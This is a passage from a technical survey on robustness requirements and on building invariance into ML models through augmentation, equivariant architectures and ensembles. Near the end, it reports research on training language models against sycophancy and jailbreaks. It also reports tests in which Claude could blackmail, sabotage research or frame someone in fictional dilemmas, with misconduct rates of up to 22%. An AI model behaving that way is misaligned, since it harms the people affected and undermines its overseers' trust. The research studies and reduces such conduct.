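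The most serious objection is that the transformations may not match real conditions. Real rain brings umbrellas and reflections as well as streaks across the image, so a program that draws only the streaks does not test how a model performs in real rain. The National Academies list the mismatch between simulated and real data among the causes of failure after deployment. Even a transformation that looks right to people may be the wrong test for a network. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise affected human accuracy in much the same way, while heavy Gaussian noise hurt the models more than heavy uniform noise did. Their measure of visual change also covers only changes to pixel values, so developers cannot use it to set a limit for rotation or a change of viewpoint. Synthetic tests are still worth using because they are cheap and reveal failures early, but a pass needs to be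 confirmed on photographs of the real condition.

### Other grounds for a requirement

Engineers who know the sensor can work out which disturbances can occur and how they affect an image. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, build on a list of thirty factors that degrade car cameras, including misaligned lenses, scratches and low light. They keep the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels, divide each into a few states and list the possible combinations. A requirement can then be, for example, that when the car is 50 meters from a crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions under a given combination of camera conditions from the list.

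The five groups of factors have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. Combining the groups would give more than 80 million, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Their definitions for lens scratches also risk being circular. They define a "low" scratch as one that is tolerable for AI perception and a "high" one as one that impairs object detection. If "tolerable" means tolerable for the current detector, the requirement only describes what that detector can already do.

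Experts can judge whether a change should affect the right answer, which physics alone cannot settle. The five clinicians in the prostate-cancer study made this judgment when they chose the features that should never raise predicted survival. AMLAS recommends that domain experts review the finished requirements, or that developers simulate a system that meets them to check whether it stays safe. An expert review records a reasoned judgment but rarely produces a number for the range.

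Regulation gives a reason to have a requirement but specifies little of its content. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that such rules alone are not enough for an auditor to know what to check. A claim can be checked only if it specifies the system, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. Technical standards are somewhat more specific. According to *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, ISO 8800 lists size, age and pose as variations that training and test data should cover.

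Incidents show that a variation matters in practice. Hu and colleagues mention Tesla cars that misclassified emergency vehicles and crashed, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins count the Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 among the failures of safety requirements. A foreseen failure can show the same thing before anyone is harmed. *PCICF* takes an example from the standard ISO 21448, where a detector fails to report a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. The corresponding requirement is that speed should not affect whether the detector reports a person. One case can show that such a requirement is needed, but not what range of speeds it should cover.

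For language models, testers often write the requirement as a template, which is a sentence with a gap, such as "The hotel in ___ was filthy". They insert different cities and require a sentiment model to give the same answer each time. Shahbeigi and Hawkins mention typos and slang as other variations that language systems should handle. One template can produce hundreds of tests, but these add no evidence that its author was right to expect the same answer. For example, changing Madrid to Chicago in "It was 30 degrees in ___" changes the meaning from a hot day to a freezing one, because Americans use Fahrenheit.

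### What practitioners still cannot trace

Safety engineers expect traceability, which means that each number in a requirement can be traced back to the hazard that justifies it. SMIRK falls short of this in places. Its four-second threshold is based on calculated braking distances, but its 93% accuracy target comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. The developers then confirmed by experiment that the target suited their system.

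The difficulty is widespread. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in 2021 and 2022 for *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and 17 of them discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones. The practitioners could often estimate how accurate a system had to be, but found it hard to work out what that implied for the data and labels. One wondered whether recognizing 99% of objects was enough. Another said that image sharpness is measurable but that its relation to a model's performance is "not at all linear". Shahbeigi and Hawkins, in their 2025 survey, found no agreed formal definition of robustness and few concrete methods for traceability. They add that AMLAS is thorough about what developers must show but gives no detailed method for deriving the requirements.

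Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to give a complete example in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their system keeps a car in the center of its highway lane, using a neural network to find the lane markings. The top-level requirement is that the probability of the car leaving the safe area is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 meters for at most 143 consecutive frames. They then assume that errors in successive frames tend to occur together and calculate that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, so it needs an accuracy of at least 0.973.

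They adopt a requirement of 0.889, which allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the 2.7% limit. They explain that other parts of the system and offline test results compensate for the difference, but they give no calculation. They nevertheless return to the 2.7% limit when they derive the network's precision and recall. The position requirement has a similar gap. It limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square meters. A limit of 0.66 square meters would permit a typical error of 0.81 meters, more than the 0.66 meters from which the limit came.

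These numbers all concern performance in a single set of conditions. For robustness, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose repeating the performance requirements in each part of the ODD in turn, for example first in sun and then in rain, until the parts cover everything relevant. Experts would decide which attributes matter, and might include road surface quality but leave out air temperature. They leave the specification of these parts to future work and derive no range for any of them. So even in this example, which the team describes as the first detailed one of its kind, the chain from the hazard stops before reaching an invariance requirement.

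## Building in a known invariance by augmentation or by architecture

Developers who know an invariance can teach it to a model through the training data, or they can design the model so that it cannot violate it. The usual way to teach it is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, write the loss as an average over transformations:

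R_aug(f) = (1/n) Σ E_T[L(f(Txᵢ), yᵢ)]

E_T averages over transformations T drawn from a chosen distribution, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction. Each transformed copy keeps the label yᵢ because T must not change the answer. For equivariance, T′yᵢ replaces yᵢ. Computing the full average would be slow, so developers usually draw one random transformation each time they train on an example.

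### How augmentation breaks a tie

In the two-feature example, where x2 = x1 in training, all pairs of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 tie. Suppose that the developer adds random noise with mean zero and variance s² to x2 and leaves the label alone. The output on a training example becomes (w1 + w2)·x1 + w2·noise. If E[x1²] = 1, the loss in excess of the unavoidable σ² is

(1 − w1 − w2)² + s²·w2²

The first term is zero for every tied pair, but the second is zero only if w2 = 0. The only minimum is therefore w1 = 1, w2 = 0, which predicts 1 at the input (1, −1).

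In theory any amount of noise is enough, but other parts of the pipeline can counteract it. For instance, a weight penalty λ(w1² + w2²) moves the weights towards (½, ½). With both the noise and the penalty, the prediction at (1, −1) is close to s²/(s² + 2λ), which is ⅓ if s² = λ and 0.98 if s² = 100λ. Adding the noise to x1 instead would produce the weights (0, 1) just as reliably.

Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, show that the augmented loss always splits in this way when L is the squared error. For an invariance,

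E_T[(f(Tx) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var_T[f(Tx)]

where f̄(x) is the average output over all transformed versions of x. The first term is the error of that average, and the second measures how much the output varies between versions. Most of the alternatives to plain augmentation differ in how they treat the second term.

### Penalties and constraints

A consistency penalty adds the disagreement between two versions of an input to the ordinary loss:

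L(f(x), y) + λ·d(f(x), f(Tx))

In the two-feature example, the average squared difference between the outputs with and without noise is s²·w2², the same term that augmentation added. A separate penalty lets the developer choose its weight λ, and it can also be computed on unlabeled data. It cannot replace the ordinary loss, because a model with constant output has a penalty of zero.

Developers can also apply the penalty inside the network. In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019) trained an image classifier with heavy augmentation and compared its internal activations for an image and a transformed copy. Relative to the differences between unrelated images, the two sets of activations were no more alike than the raw pixels of the image and its copy. The researchers then penalized differences between the activations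 for copies of the same image. They divided these differences by the average difference within the batch so that the network could not lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations. The penalty made the activations more invariant in every layer except the last. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it, and training took about 10% longer. The experiment did not measure whether the final answers also became more stable.

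With a penalty, the developer chooses λ and finds out afterwards how much invariance it bought. Hounie and colleagues reverse this. They minimize the ordinary loss subject to a limit on the loss for transformed inputs:

average over the data of max_T L(f(Tx), y) ≤ ε

The developer specifies only ε and the set of transformations T. The constraint determines the augmentation distribution, because the worst-case loss over T equals the highest average loss that any distribution over T can produce. The distribution that produces it concentrates on the transformations where the current model's loss is highest, and it varies by example. The practical algorithm uses a smoother version, which draws transformations roughly in proportion to their current loss.

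A multiplier γ controls the amount of augmentation. It rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once the model satisfies it. Training uses a transformed copy of an example with probability γ/(1 + γ) and the original otherwise. If ordinary training already satisfies the constraint, augmentation fades out.

This is close to training directly on an invariance requirement with a tolerance, except that it limits the loss rather than changes in the output. The tolerance also leaves some underspecification. Suppose that in the two-feature example s² = 1 and the constraint lets the average loss with noise exceed its minimum by 0.01. Every tied pair with w2 between −0.1 and 0.1 then satisfies the constraint, and predictions at (1, −1) range from 0.8 to 1.2. Hounie and colleagues also warn that their algorithm may return a model that violates the constraint, so developers still have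 to test the model.

### Learning the range from data

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) presents Augerino, a method for learning the range of transformations as well. It draws rotation angles between −θ and θ and adjusts θ by gradient descent together with the network's weights. The ordinary loss does little to widen the range, so the method adds a small reward for a larger θ. The range then grows until the rotations start to turn 6s into 9s, which raises the loss sharply.

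On randomly rotated digits, Augerino learned to rotate images through the full circle and reached 98.9% accuracy. Another task used pictures of two video-game characters, all within 45 degrees of upright or upside down, and the label depended on both the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned a rotation range of about 45 degrees for this task. When the label was the angle of a rotated face, it learned not to rotate the images.

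Augerino works where too wide a range would conflict with the training data. Turning a 4 upside down conflicts with nothing in an ordinary set of digits, so its reward for wider ranges would widen the range there whether or not the invariance were true. In the two-feature example, it could equally well add noise to x2 and settle on (1, 0), or add noise to x1 and settle on (0, 1).

### Averaging outputs and equivariant layers

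At test time, Augerino also averages the network's outputs over several transformed copies of the input, which replaces f(x) with the f̄(x) of the earlier formula. If the transformations form a finite group and all have equal weight, f̄ is exactly invariant, because transforming the input only changes the order of the terms in the average. Rotations of up to 15 degrees do not form a group, so the invariance is only approximate. Equivariant tasks require transforming each output back before averaging.

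Suppose that the output should not change when x2 changes sign. Averaging over both signs gives

½[(w1·x1 + w2·x2) + (w1·x1 − w2·x2)] = w1·x1

for any weights. But if ordinary training has produced (½, ½), the averaged model predicts ½·x1 everywhere. It is perfectly invariant and now wrong even on the training data. Training has to take the symmetry into account too. Augmentation with sign flips gives the excess loss (w1 − 1)² + w2², whose only minimum is (1, 0). Training on the averaged output gives only (w1 − 1)², which leaves w2 undetermined. That does no harm as long as the developer keeps averaging after training.

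Designers can instead build the symmetry into each layer. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the layer's output. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, give the general condition for a layer with weight matrix W:

W·P = P′·W

where P transforms the layer's input and P′ its output. Take a layer with inputs u and v whose outputs are a·u + b·v and b·u + a·v. Swapping u and v swaps the outputs, whatever values training gives to a and b. If the next layer adds the two outputs, the total is (a + b)(u + v), which the swap leaves unchanged. The functions between layers preserve the symmetry if they treat both outputs alike. The invariance comes from the pattern of shared weights and not from their values, so training cannot break it, and it also holds for inputs unlike any in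 the training data.

Images complicate this because a pixel grid fits onto itself after a 90-degree rotation but not after a 20-degree one. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) identifies aliasing as the main way networks lose equivariance to continuous transformations, even when their designers built it in. Aliasing is the distortion that arises when a grid is too coarse for the detail it carries.

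### Does training on transformed copies suffice?

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) compared the approaches on points in a ring whose labels alternate like n petals, so that a rotation by 360/n degrees preserves the label. Adly tested each type of network on training sets of 50 to 6,400 points to find the smallest with which at least three of five seeds reached 80% accuracy. With four petals, a network that averaged its outputs over the four rotations needed 50 points. A network that used all four rotations in training but only one orientation at test time never reached 80%. With test-time averaging added, it also needed 50 points. With twelve petals, both averaging networks needed 1,600 points, and the one without test-time averaging failed again.

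This failure is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, because Adly's augmented network averaged its outputs over the rotations before calculating the training loss, so the loss did not penalize variation between them. It corresponds to the loss (w1 − 1)² in the sign-flip example, which leaves w2 at an arbitrary value that then affects the output for a single test input. Ordinary augmentation calculates a separate loss for each copy and would push w2 to zero. The match with the invariant network is also expected, since with test-time averaging the two perform the same computation. The result therefore shows only that a model trained on averaged outputs also needs averaging at test time.

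Adly also tried averaging over rotations by the wrong angle, which did clearly worse than averaging over the right ones and probably worse than not averaging at all. In theory, the right symmetry reduces the data needed by a factor of n, but Adly's estimates of the reduction were too imprecise to confirm this.

Nowara and colleagues tested ordinary augmentation on a much harder problem, generating three-dimensional molecules. They compared VoxMol, a convolutional network with 111 million weights trained on randomly rotated molecules, with an equivariant version of 0.5 million weights. The equivariant network trained so slowly that a larger one was impractical. Each network started from a known molecule and generated variations on it. If a network is equivariant, rotating the starting molecule should not affect the quality of the variations.

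| Network | Stable molecules, start not rotated | Stable molecules, start rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 41% | 41% |
| VoxMol with augmentation | 72% | 71% |
| VoxMol without augmentation | 66% | 61% |
| VoxMol with augmentation, half the data | 75% | 70% |

Augmentation came close to built-in equivariance only with the full dataset and the largest network. The chemical properties of the generated molecules followed the same pattern. Because of the difference in size, the table is a poor guide to which approach produces better molecules. The equivariant network's output was more varied, with 95% unique molecules against 57%. VoxMol learned equivariance from as little as 1% of the data on the simpler task of removing noise from a molecule.

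The team also trained VoxMol to predict how far a molecule's shape departs from a sphere. When the network learned to remove noise at the same time, selecting by average error would have favored training without augmentation, which gave an error of 0.035 against 0.046 with augmentation. But without augmentation, the network's predictions for rotated versions of the same molecule differed by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.019 with augmentation.

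### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained on every transformed copy of the data, is exactly equivariant for every input and at every stage of training, even though the individual networks need not be. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width and to random augmentation.

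In the sign-flip example, networks with weights (w1, w2) and (w1, −w2) are equally likely before training. Training on the augmented data preserves the symmetry between them, so they remain mirror images throughout, and the w2 terms cancel when the ensemble averages their outputs. The argument requires a symmetric distribution of starting weights and an architecture without a built-in bias against the symmetry. A lopsided convolutional filter, for example, violates the second condition for rotations. The networks need not have learned anything, so an ensemble can be invariant long before it is accurate.

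Real ensembles are finite, but Gerken and Kessel found that they come close to exact invariance. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter-turn. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied under rotation by 82% of a typical energy, compared with 0.8% for large ensembles. In another experiment, they trained networks on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer for 15.2 of the 16 orientations on average, compared with 12.8 for single networks trained with augmentation and 15.1 for a network with built-in rotation equivariance. The built-in equivariance was slightly inexact because of interpolation between pixels.

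Training 100 networks takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues studied a substitute that needs less, which is to average the weights that a single network passes through late in training. In tests on images and molecules with augmented data, this averaging improved equivariance by more than the general gain in performance would explain.

### Equivariance with more data and computing power

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested whether a built-in symmetry matters less as data and computing power grow. They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict the next positions of rigid objects in simulated collisions, with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary model's at every budget. With little data, augmentation closed the gap if training went through the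 examples thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

In the fitted curve for the ordinary transformer, error falls as the budget to the power 0.268, so halving the error would take about 13 times the computing power. This is a large advantage for equivariance, but the budgets count theoretical operations. Training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, and a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the advantage. The ratio of the errors also shrinks from 2.3 to 1.8 over the range of budgets in the fitted curves, although the uncertainty is too large to be sure of this trend. The study covers one task, and its largest budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

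### Teaching a language model to ignore a cue

No known architecture makes a language model invariant to a user's irrelevant remarks, so developers have to train the model to ignore them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied consistency training to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Each question had a clean version and a version in which the user expressed a preference for a wrong answer.

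Two methods have been compared for training a model to treat an altered question like the clean one. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's response to the clean question and trains the model to give that response to the altered one. Activation consistency training (ACT) penalizes the squared difference between the model's activations for the altered question and the original model's activations for the clean one, over the text that both versions share at the end. Neither method needs correct answers from an outside source.

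The table gives the share of test questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer, with accuracy on the clean questions in brackets.

| Model | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
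| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

Both methods helped the four Gemma models considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy, except when ACT was used on the smallest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and ACT barely changed it. Training Gemini on older responses from a weaker model reduced its accuracy on clean questions to 66.4%, which supports training a model on its own responses.

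A perfectly invariant model would not score 100%, because it would sometimes choose the user's wrong answer without any prompting. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the clean questions wrong. If it spread these errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular one 13% of the time, so perfect invariance would give a score of about 87%. In a separate experiment, Irpan and colleagues overwrote the model's activations for the altered question with those for the clean one, and the score rose to 86%. Training raised the score to only 64%, so it achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

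Consistency training copies whatever the model does with the clean prompt, including its mistakes. It can also change the model's behavior on prompts where it shouldn't. Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. They trained only on requests that the model refused without the disguise. On one test, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

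## Whether invariance learned from augmentation extends beyond the augmented range

An exact invariance built into an architecture holds for every input. Data augmentation penalizes variation only on the transformed copies used in training, so the model may not be invariant on other inputs. The transformation may be larger than any in training, such as a rotation of 40 degrees after training on rotations of up to 15. The inputs may be unfamiliar, such as rotated letters after training on rotated digits. Or a familiar class may appear in an unfamiliar pose, such as a truck seen from the side when the training data show cars from every side but trucks only from the front. Success in one of these cases does not imply success in the others.

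### Why the linear example extends and a network need not

In the two-feature example, adding noise to x2 moved its weight w2 to zero. The output then stays the same however much x2 changes and whatever the value of x1, even if the noise in training was tiny. This happens because the model is linear, so the single weight w2 determines the response to every change in x2.

A neural network has no such restriction. Suppose that the noise always lies between −1 and 1, so that x2 never differs from x1 by more than 1 in the augmented data, and consider the model

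f(x1, x2) = x1 + c·max(0, |x2 − x1| − 1)

The second term is zero for every augmented training example, so all values of c give the same loss. At the input (1, −1), the features differ by 2 and the model predicts 1 + c, which can be any number. Augmentation has removed the underspecification only within its range, and held-out data with the same augmentation would not reveal the problem. A small network can represent this function. A similar term that is zero only for familiar values of x1 would break the invariance on unfamiliar inputs.

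The architecture and training method may favor models that extend the learned invariance beyond the augmented range, and experiments can test whether they do.

### Small shifts of unfamiliar images

Early evidence came from *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, in which Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested classifiers trained on randomly cropped ImageNet photographs. Because of the random cropping, training was as likely to include a picture as the same picture moved by one pixel. They moved 1,000 test photographs by a single pixel, which people cannot notice, and counted how often the classifier's top prediction changed. For one version of ResNet-50, it changed in 14% of photographs cropped as in training, and in 29% when they first shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background. For another version, the figures were 6% and 20%.

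The shift was well within the augmented range, so the difference must come from the images. Azulay and Weiss checked this by varying how much they shrank the photographs. Predictions changed about 10% of the time when the photograph was close to the size the network expected. When it was less than half the expected width, modern networks' predictions changed about 30% of the time. They then left the photographs at normal size and measured how closely each resembled its ten nearest neighbors in the training set. Predictions hardly ever changed for the most typical photographs but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

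Azulay and Weiss's explanation is that ImageNet photographers center their subjects. Almost all the Tibetan terrier pictures, for example, are close-ups of the dog's face. A network can reach zero training error by ignoring small shifts of such close-ups, and nothing in the loss makes it ignore the same shifts when the terrier is a small figure in a garden. Typical photographs also produce more confident predictions, which are harder to overturn, but they found that confidence seemed to predict stability less well than resemblance to the training images did.

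They also used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, to test whether the learned invariance extended to other image sizes. They trained one network on randomly shrunk and shifted images and another on randomly enlarged and cropped images. In each case, augmentation made predictions more stable mainly at the sizes used in training.

Convolution did not supply the missing invariance, because most convolutional networks keep only some of the image positions from one layer to the next. In one tested network, these reductions multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance is expected for only one shift in 3,600. A network that kept every position was fully invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10, even at image sizes not seen in training, and was about as accurate as an ordinary one (around 80%). This design takes too much computation for large photographs. Blurring the signal before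 each reduction takes less computation, but a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions for shrunken photographs.

These networks are now old, and later results are somewhat more favorable. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network on randomly rotated digits, then tested them on images from other datasets, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The networks' internal features varied much less under rotation than those of untrained networks, and only a little more than those of networks with built-in rotation equivariance. Some of the learned invariance therefore carried over to new kinds of image.

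In the final outputs, however, the untrained networks varied least and the augmented ones most. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks barely respond to their input. Stable output on very unfamiliar images can therefore reflect insensitivity rather than learned invariance. Kvinge and colleagues describe the extension as mild and suggest using an equivariant architecture when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely. The individual networks that Gerken and Kessel trained on rotated images of clothing were likewise only partly invariant on handwritten digits.

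### Classes that training never shows in every pose

A child who handles toys from every side but almost always sees heavy furniture upright can presumably still recognize an overturned chair. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) asks whether a network can similarly transfer an invariance from classes it has seen in every pose to a class it has seen in only some.

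Perin and Deny rotated every MNIST digit in steps of 45 degrees, giving eight poses, and then withheld one pose of one digit, such as the upright 5. They trained a network on the other nine digits in all eight poses and on the 5 in the other seven. They held out a random tenth of these images as the ordinary test set and used the upright 5s as a second. They repeated this with each digit in turn for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

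All three scored almost as well on the ordinary test as on the training data, but considerably worse on the withheld pose, so the ordinary test alone would not have revealed the failure. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data, instead of the usual 20, did not help.

The 6 and the 9 make the second test unfairly hard. When upright 9s are withheld, the training data still contain upside-down 6s, so a network that labels the withheld 9s "6" is following its training data. The same happens when upright 6s are withheld. This could explain part of the drop in the average, but not a failure on the other eight digits.

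Accuracy on the withheld pose rose as Perin and Deny used more angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. But the networks may have succeeded without learning about rotation. With eight poses, the nearest training pose is 45 degrees from the withheld one, whereas with 36 it would be 10 degrees away, and the network would only have to recognize a slightly tilted 5.

### The kernel explanation

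Perin and Deny support this interpretation with a theory of very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitably scaled weights, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression. The prediction for a new image is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with coefficients that depend only on how similar the images are. The architecture determines the measure of similarity, called the kernel.

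Take two digits with the labels +1 and −1, each in N poses, and arrange the 2N images in a ring so that the digits alternate. If similarity depends only on the distance around the ring, the error on a single withheld image is

error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all patterns)

Each λ is the strength of one wave-like pattern in the similarities around the ring. The patterns range from a constant one to one that changes sign at every step, as the labels do. The strength of this last pattern is λ_N. The network predicts the correct label multiplied by (1 − error), so it picks the right digit if the error is below 1.

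The smallest case has two poses per digit. Let the similarity be 1 between an image and itself, b between the two poses of one digit, and a between images of different digits. The constant pattern then has strength 1 + 2a + b, the alternating pattern has strength 1 − 2a + b, and the other two patterns each have strength 1 − b.

| Similarity of the two poses of one digit (b) | Similarity of different digits (a) | Error | Prediction (correct label +1) |
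|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |

The prediction has the right sign in the first row and the wrong sign in the second. In both rows, the training data contain both poses of the other digit, but having both affects the prediction only through the similarities. The second row is realistic, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

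The error falls when the classes are farther apart or the orbits are denser. Greater separation between the classes strengthens the alternating pattern, which makes 1/λ_N smaller. Denser orbits contain more poses of each image, so neighboring poses are closer together. Many of the other patterns then become very weak, which raises the average of 1/λ and reduces the error. Both effects are gradual. Perin and Deny found no sudden improvement like the one that might occur if a network learned that rotation never changes a digit.

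The formula also covers architectures with the right symmetry built in. If a convolutional network keeps every position and averages over all of them at the end, any shifted copy of an image is as similar to the original as the original is to itself. Some patterns then have zero strength, the average of 1/λ becomes infinite, and the error on a withheld shift is zero. Without the final averaging, zero error is no longer guaranteed.

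One result is harder to reconcile with Perin and Deny's conclusion that a network can't learn a symmetry that isn't built into its design. The convolutional network with final averaging had remarkably low errors on rotated digits, although nothing in its design makes it invariant to rotation. Perin and Deny speculate that this is because small patches of a digit look alike before and after rotation. When they used filters that did not overlap, the network failed on some pairs of digits. An architecture can evidently help with a symmetry it wasn't designed for, but it isn't guaranteed to.

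The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, whereas the features of real networks change. Real digits do not form a perfectly regular ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make them regular. They justified this by how well the formula then matched the computed errors. The theory's predictions for all ten digits followed the accuracy of an ordinary trained network as the number of angles grew, but this test used only 13 original images per digit. Perin and Deny leave open whether other datasets, deeper networks or other ways of scaling the weights would allow a network to learn the symmetry. They also point to methods that train on pairs of images linked by a transformation, which partly extend three-dimensional rotations to new kinds of object.

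For image rotations, developers can avoid the problem by augmenting every class. This is harder for changes that software cannot apply to a finished photograph, such as showing the same truck from behind. For these changes, the data may well cover some classes much better than others, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that invariance learned on the well-covered classes will transfer to the rest.

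### What exact equivariance guarantees

If a model is exactly equivariant, its accuracy in one orientation determines its accuracy in all the others. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, a single-author study with laptop-scale experiments, proves this for models that predict how a scene will change after an action. An encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and F(x, a) predicts the encoding of the next observation z from the current observation x and the action a. Let T rotate the scene and the action, and let T′ be the matching rotation of the encodings. If the encoder and the predictor are both equivariant, then

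‖F(Tx, Ta) − E(Tz)‖ = ‖T′F(x, a) − T′E(z)‖ = ‖F(x, a) − E(z)‖

The last step holds because rotating a vector does not change its length. Wang divides the squared error by the squared actual change in the encoding, which rotation also leaves the same. The relative error is therefore constant across all rotations.

The proof does not depend on the weights, so the result holds even for an untrained model. Wang therefore treats a measured ratio of 1.00 between the errors at new and trained angles as a check on the code rather than as independent evidence. The informative measurements come from ordinary networks, which Wang trained on a limited range of angles without rotation augmentation. In a simulated block-pushing task, their error at the worst new angles was a median of 12.7 times their error at the trained angles. For three-dimensional point clouds, the factor was 17.2. On recorded movements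 of a real robot arm, the error averaged over random rotations was 11.4 times the original error.

Augmentation over the whole group of rotations reduced the factor to between 1.06 and 1.46, so most of the gap came from angles missing in training. A developer who can augment over the full range gets much of the benefit of an equivariant design, but not exact equivariance.

In the block-pushing task, Wang also measured the error separately for each predicted quantity. A model that predicted no change would get an error of 1.

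| Predicted quantity | Equivariant model, all angles | Ordinary network, trained angles | Ordinary network, worst new angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the pusher | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.089 |
| Position of the block | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Direction of the block | 0.56 | 0.77 | 2.33 |

The pusher's motion is nearly linear, and Wang argues that this is why predictions of it extend to new angles, much as the linear two-feature model's do. The ordinary network's error for the pusher stayed small but rose about fiftyfold, and its predictions of the block's direction became worse than useless.

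The table also shows that the equivariant model's error can be constant across angles without being low. For the block, it was 0.56 at every angle, a little over half the error of predicting no change. In the three-dimensional task, the model's overall error was 0.23 in one experiment and about 0.43 in another. Equivariance makes the model equally accurate at every orientation, but it doesn't improve accuracy at the trained angles, where larger ordinary networks did about as well or better in some tests.

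The guarantee also depends on the world having the symmetry. When Wang made a simulated world less symmetric, the equivariant model's error at new angles rose, but it stayed below the ordinary network's even when the symmetry was more than half broken.

A system can fail to be equivariant even when its model is. Wang used the models to choose actions in 48 block-turning tasks and then rotated each task. With a planner that had the same symmetry, the equivariant model's final angle error did not change, while the ordinary network's grew by 3.7 degrees on average. The original planner limited actions to a square, which most rotations change. With that planner, the equivariant model's results on individual tasks changed by up to 34 degrees, though the average change was close to zero. A developer who needs an invariant system therefore has to check the parts around the model too.

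### Training a language model on cases like the test

A related problem arises when developers train a language model to behave well in situations they cannot fully list. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, each with a response that avoided the misconduct, reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas and explained its reasoning, worked as well on the test and gave the best overall result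 on an older version of the audit. As with augmentation, good behavior near the training cases did not establish good behavior further away. The success of the advice data is harder to compare with augmentation, because no defined transformation turns one dilemma into another, so nobody can measure how far an audit lies outside the trained range. The advice data also differed from the test-like data in format and subject, so the comparison does not prove that learning the reasons led to the better audit result.

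## Learning what is invariant from several environments

Data augmentation and equivariant architectures require developers to name the transformation that should not matter, but often nobody can. Scans from two hospitals may differ in ways that no one has listed, and some of these differences may help a model predict the label for the wrong reasons. Developers can instead train on data from several environments, record which environment each example came from, and look for relations that hold in all of them.

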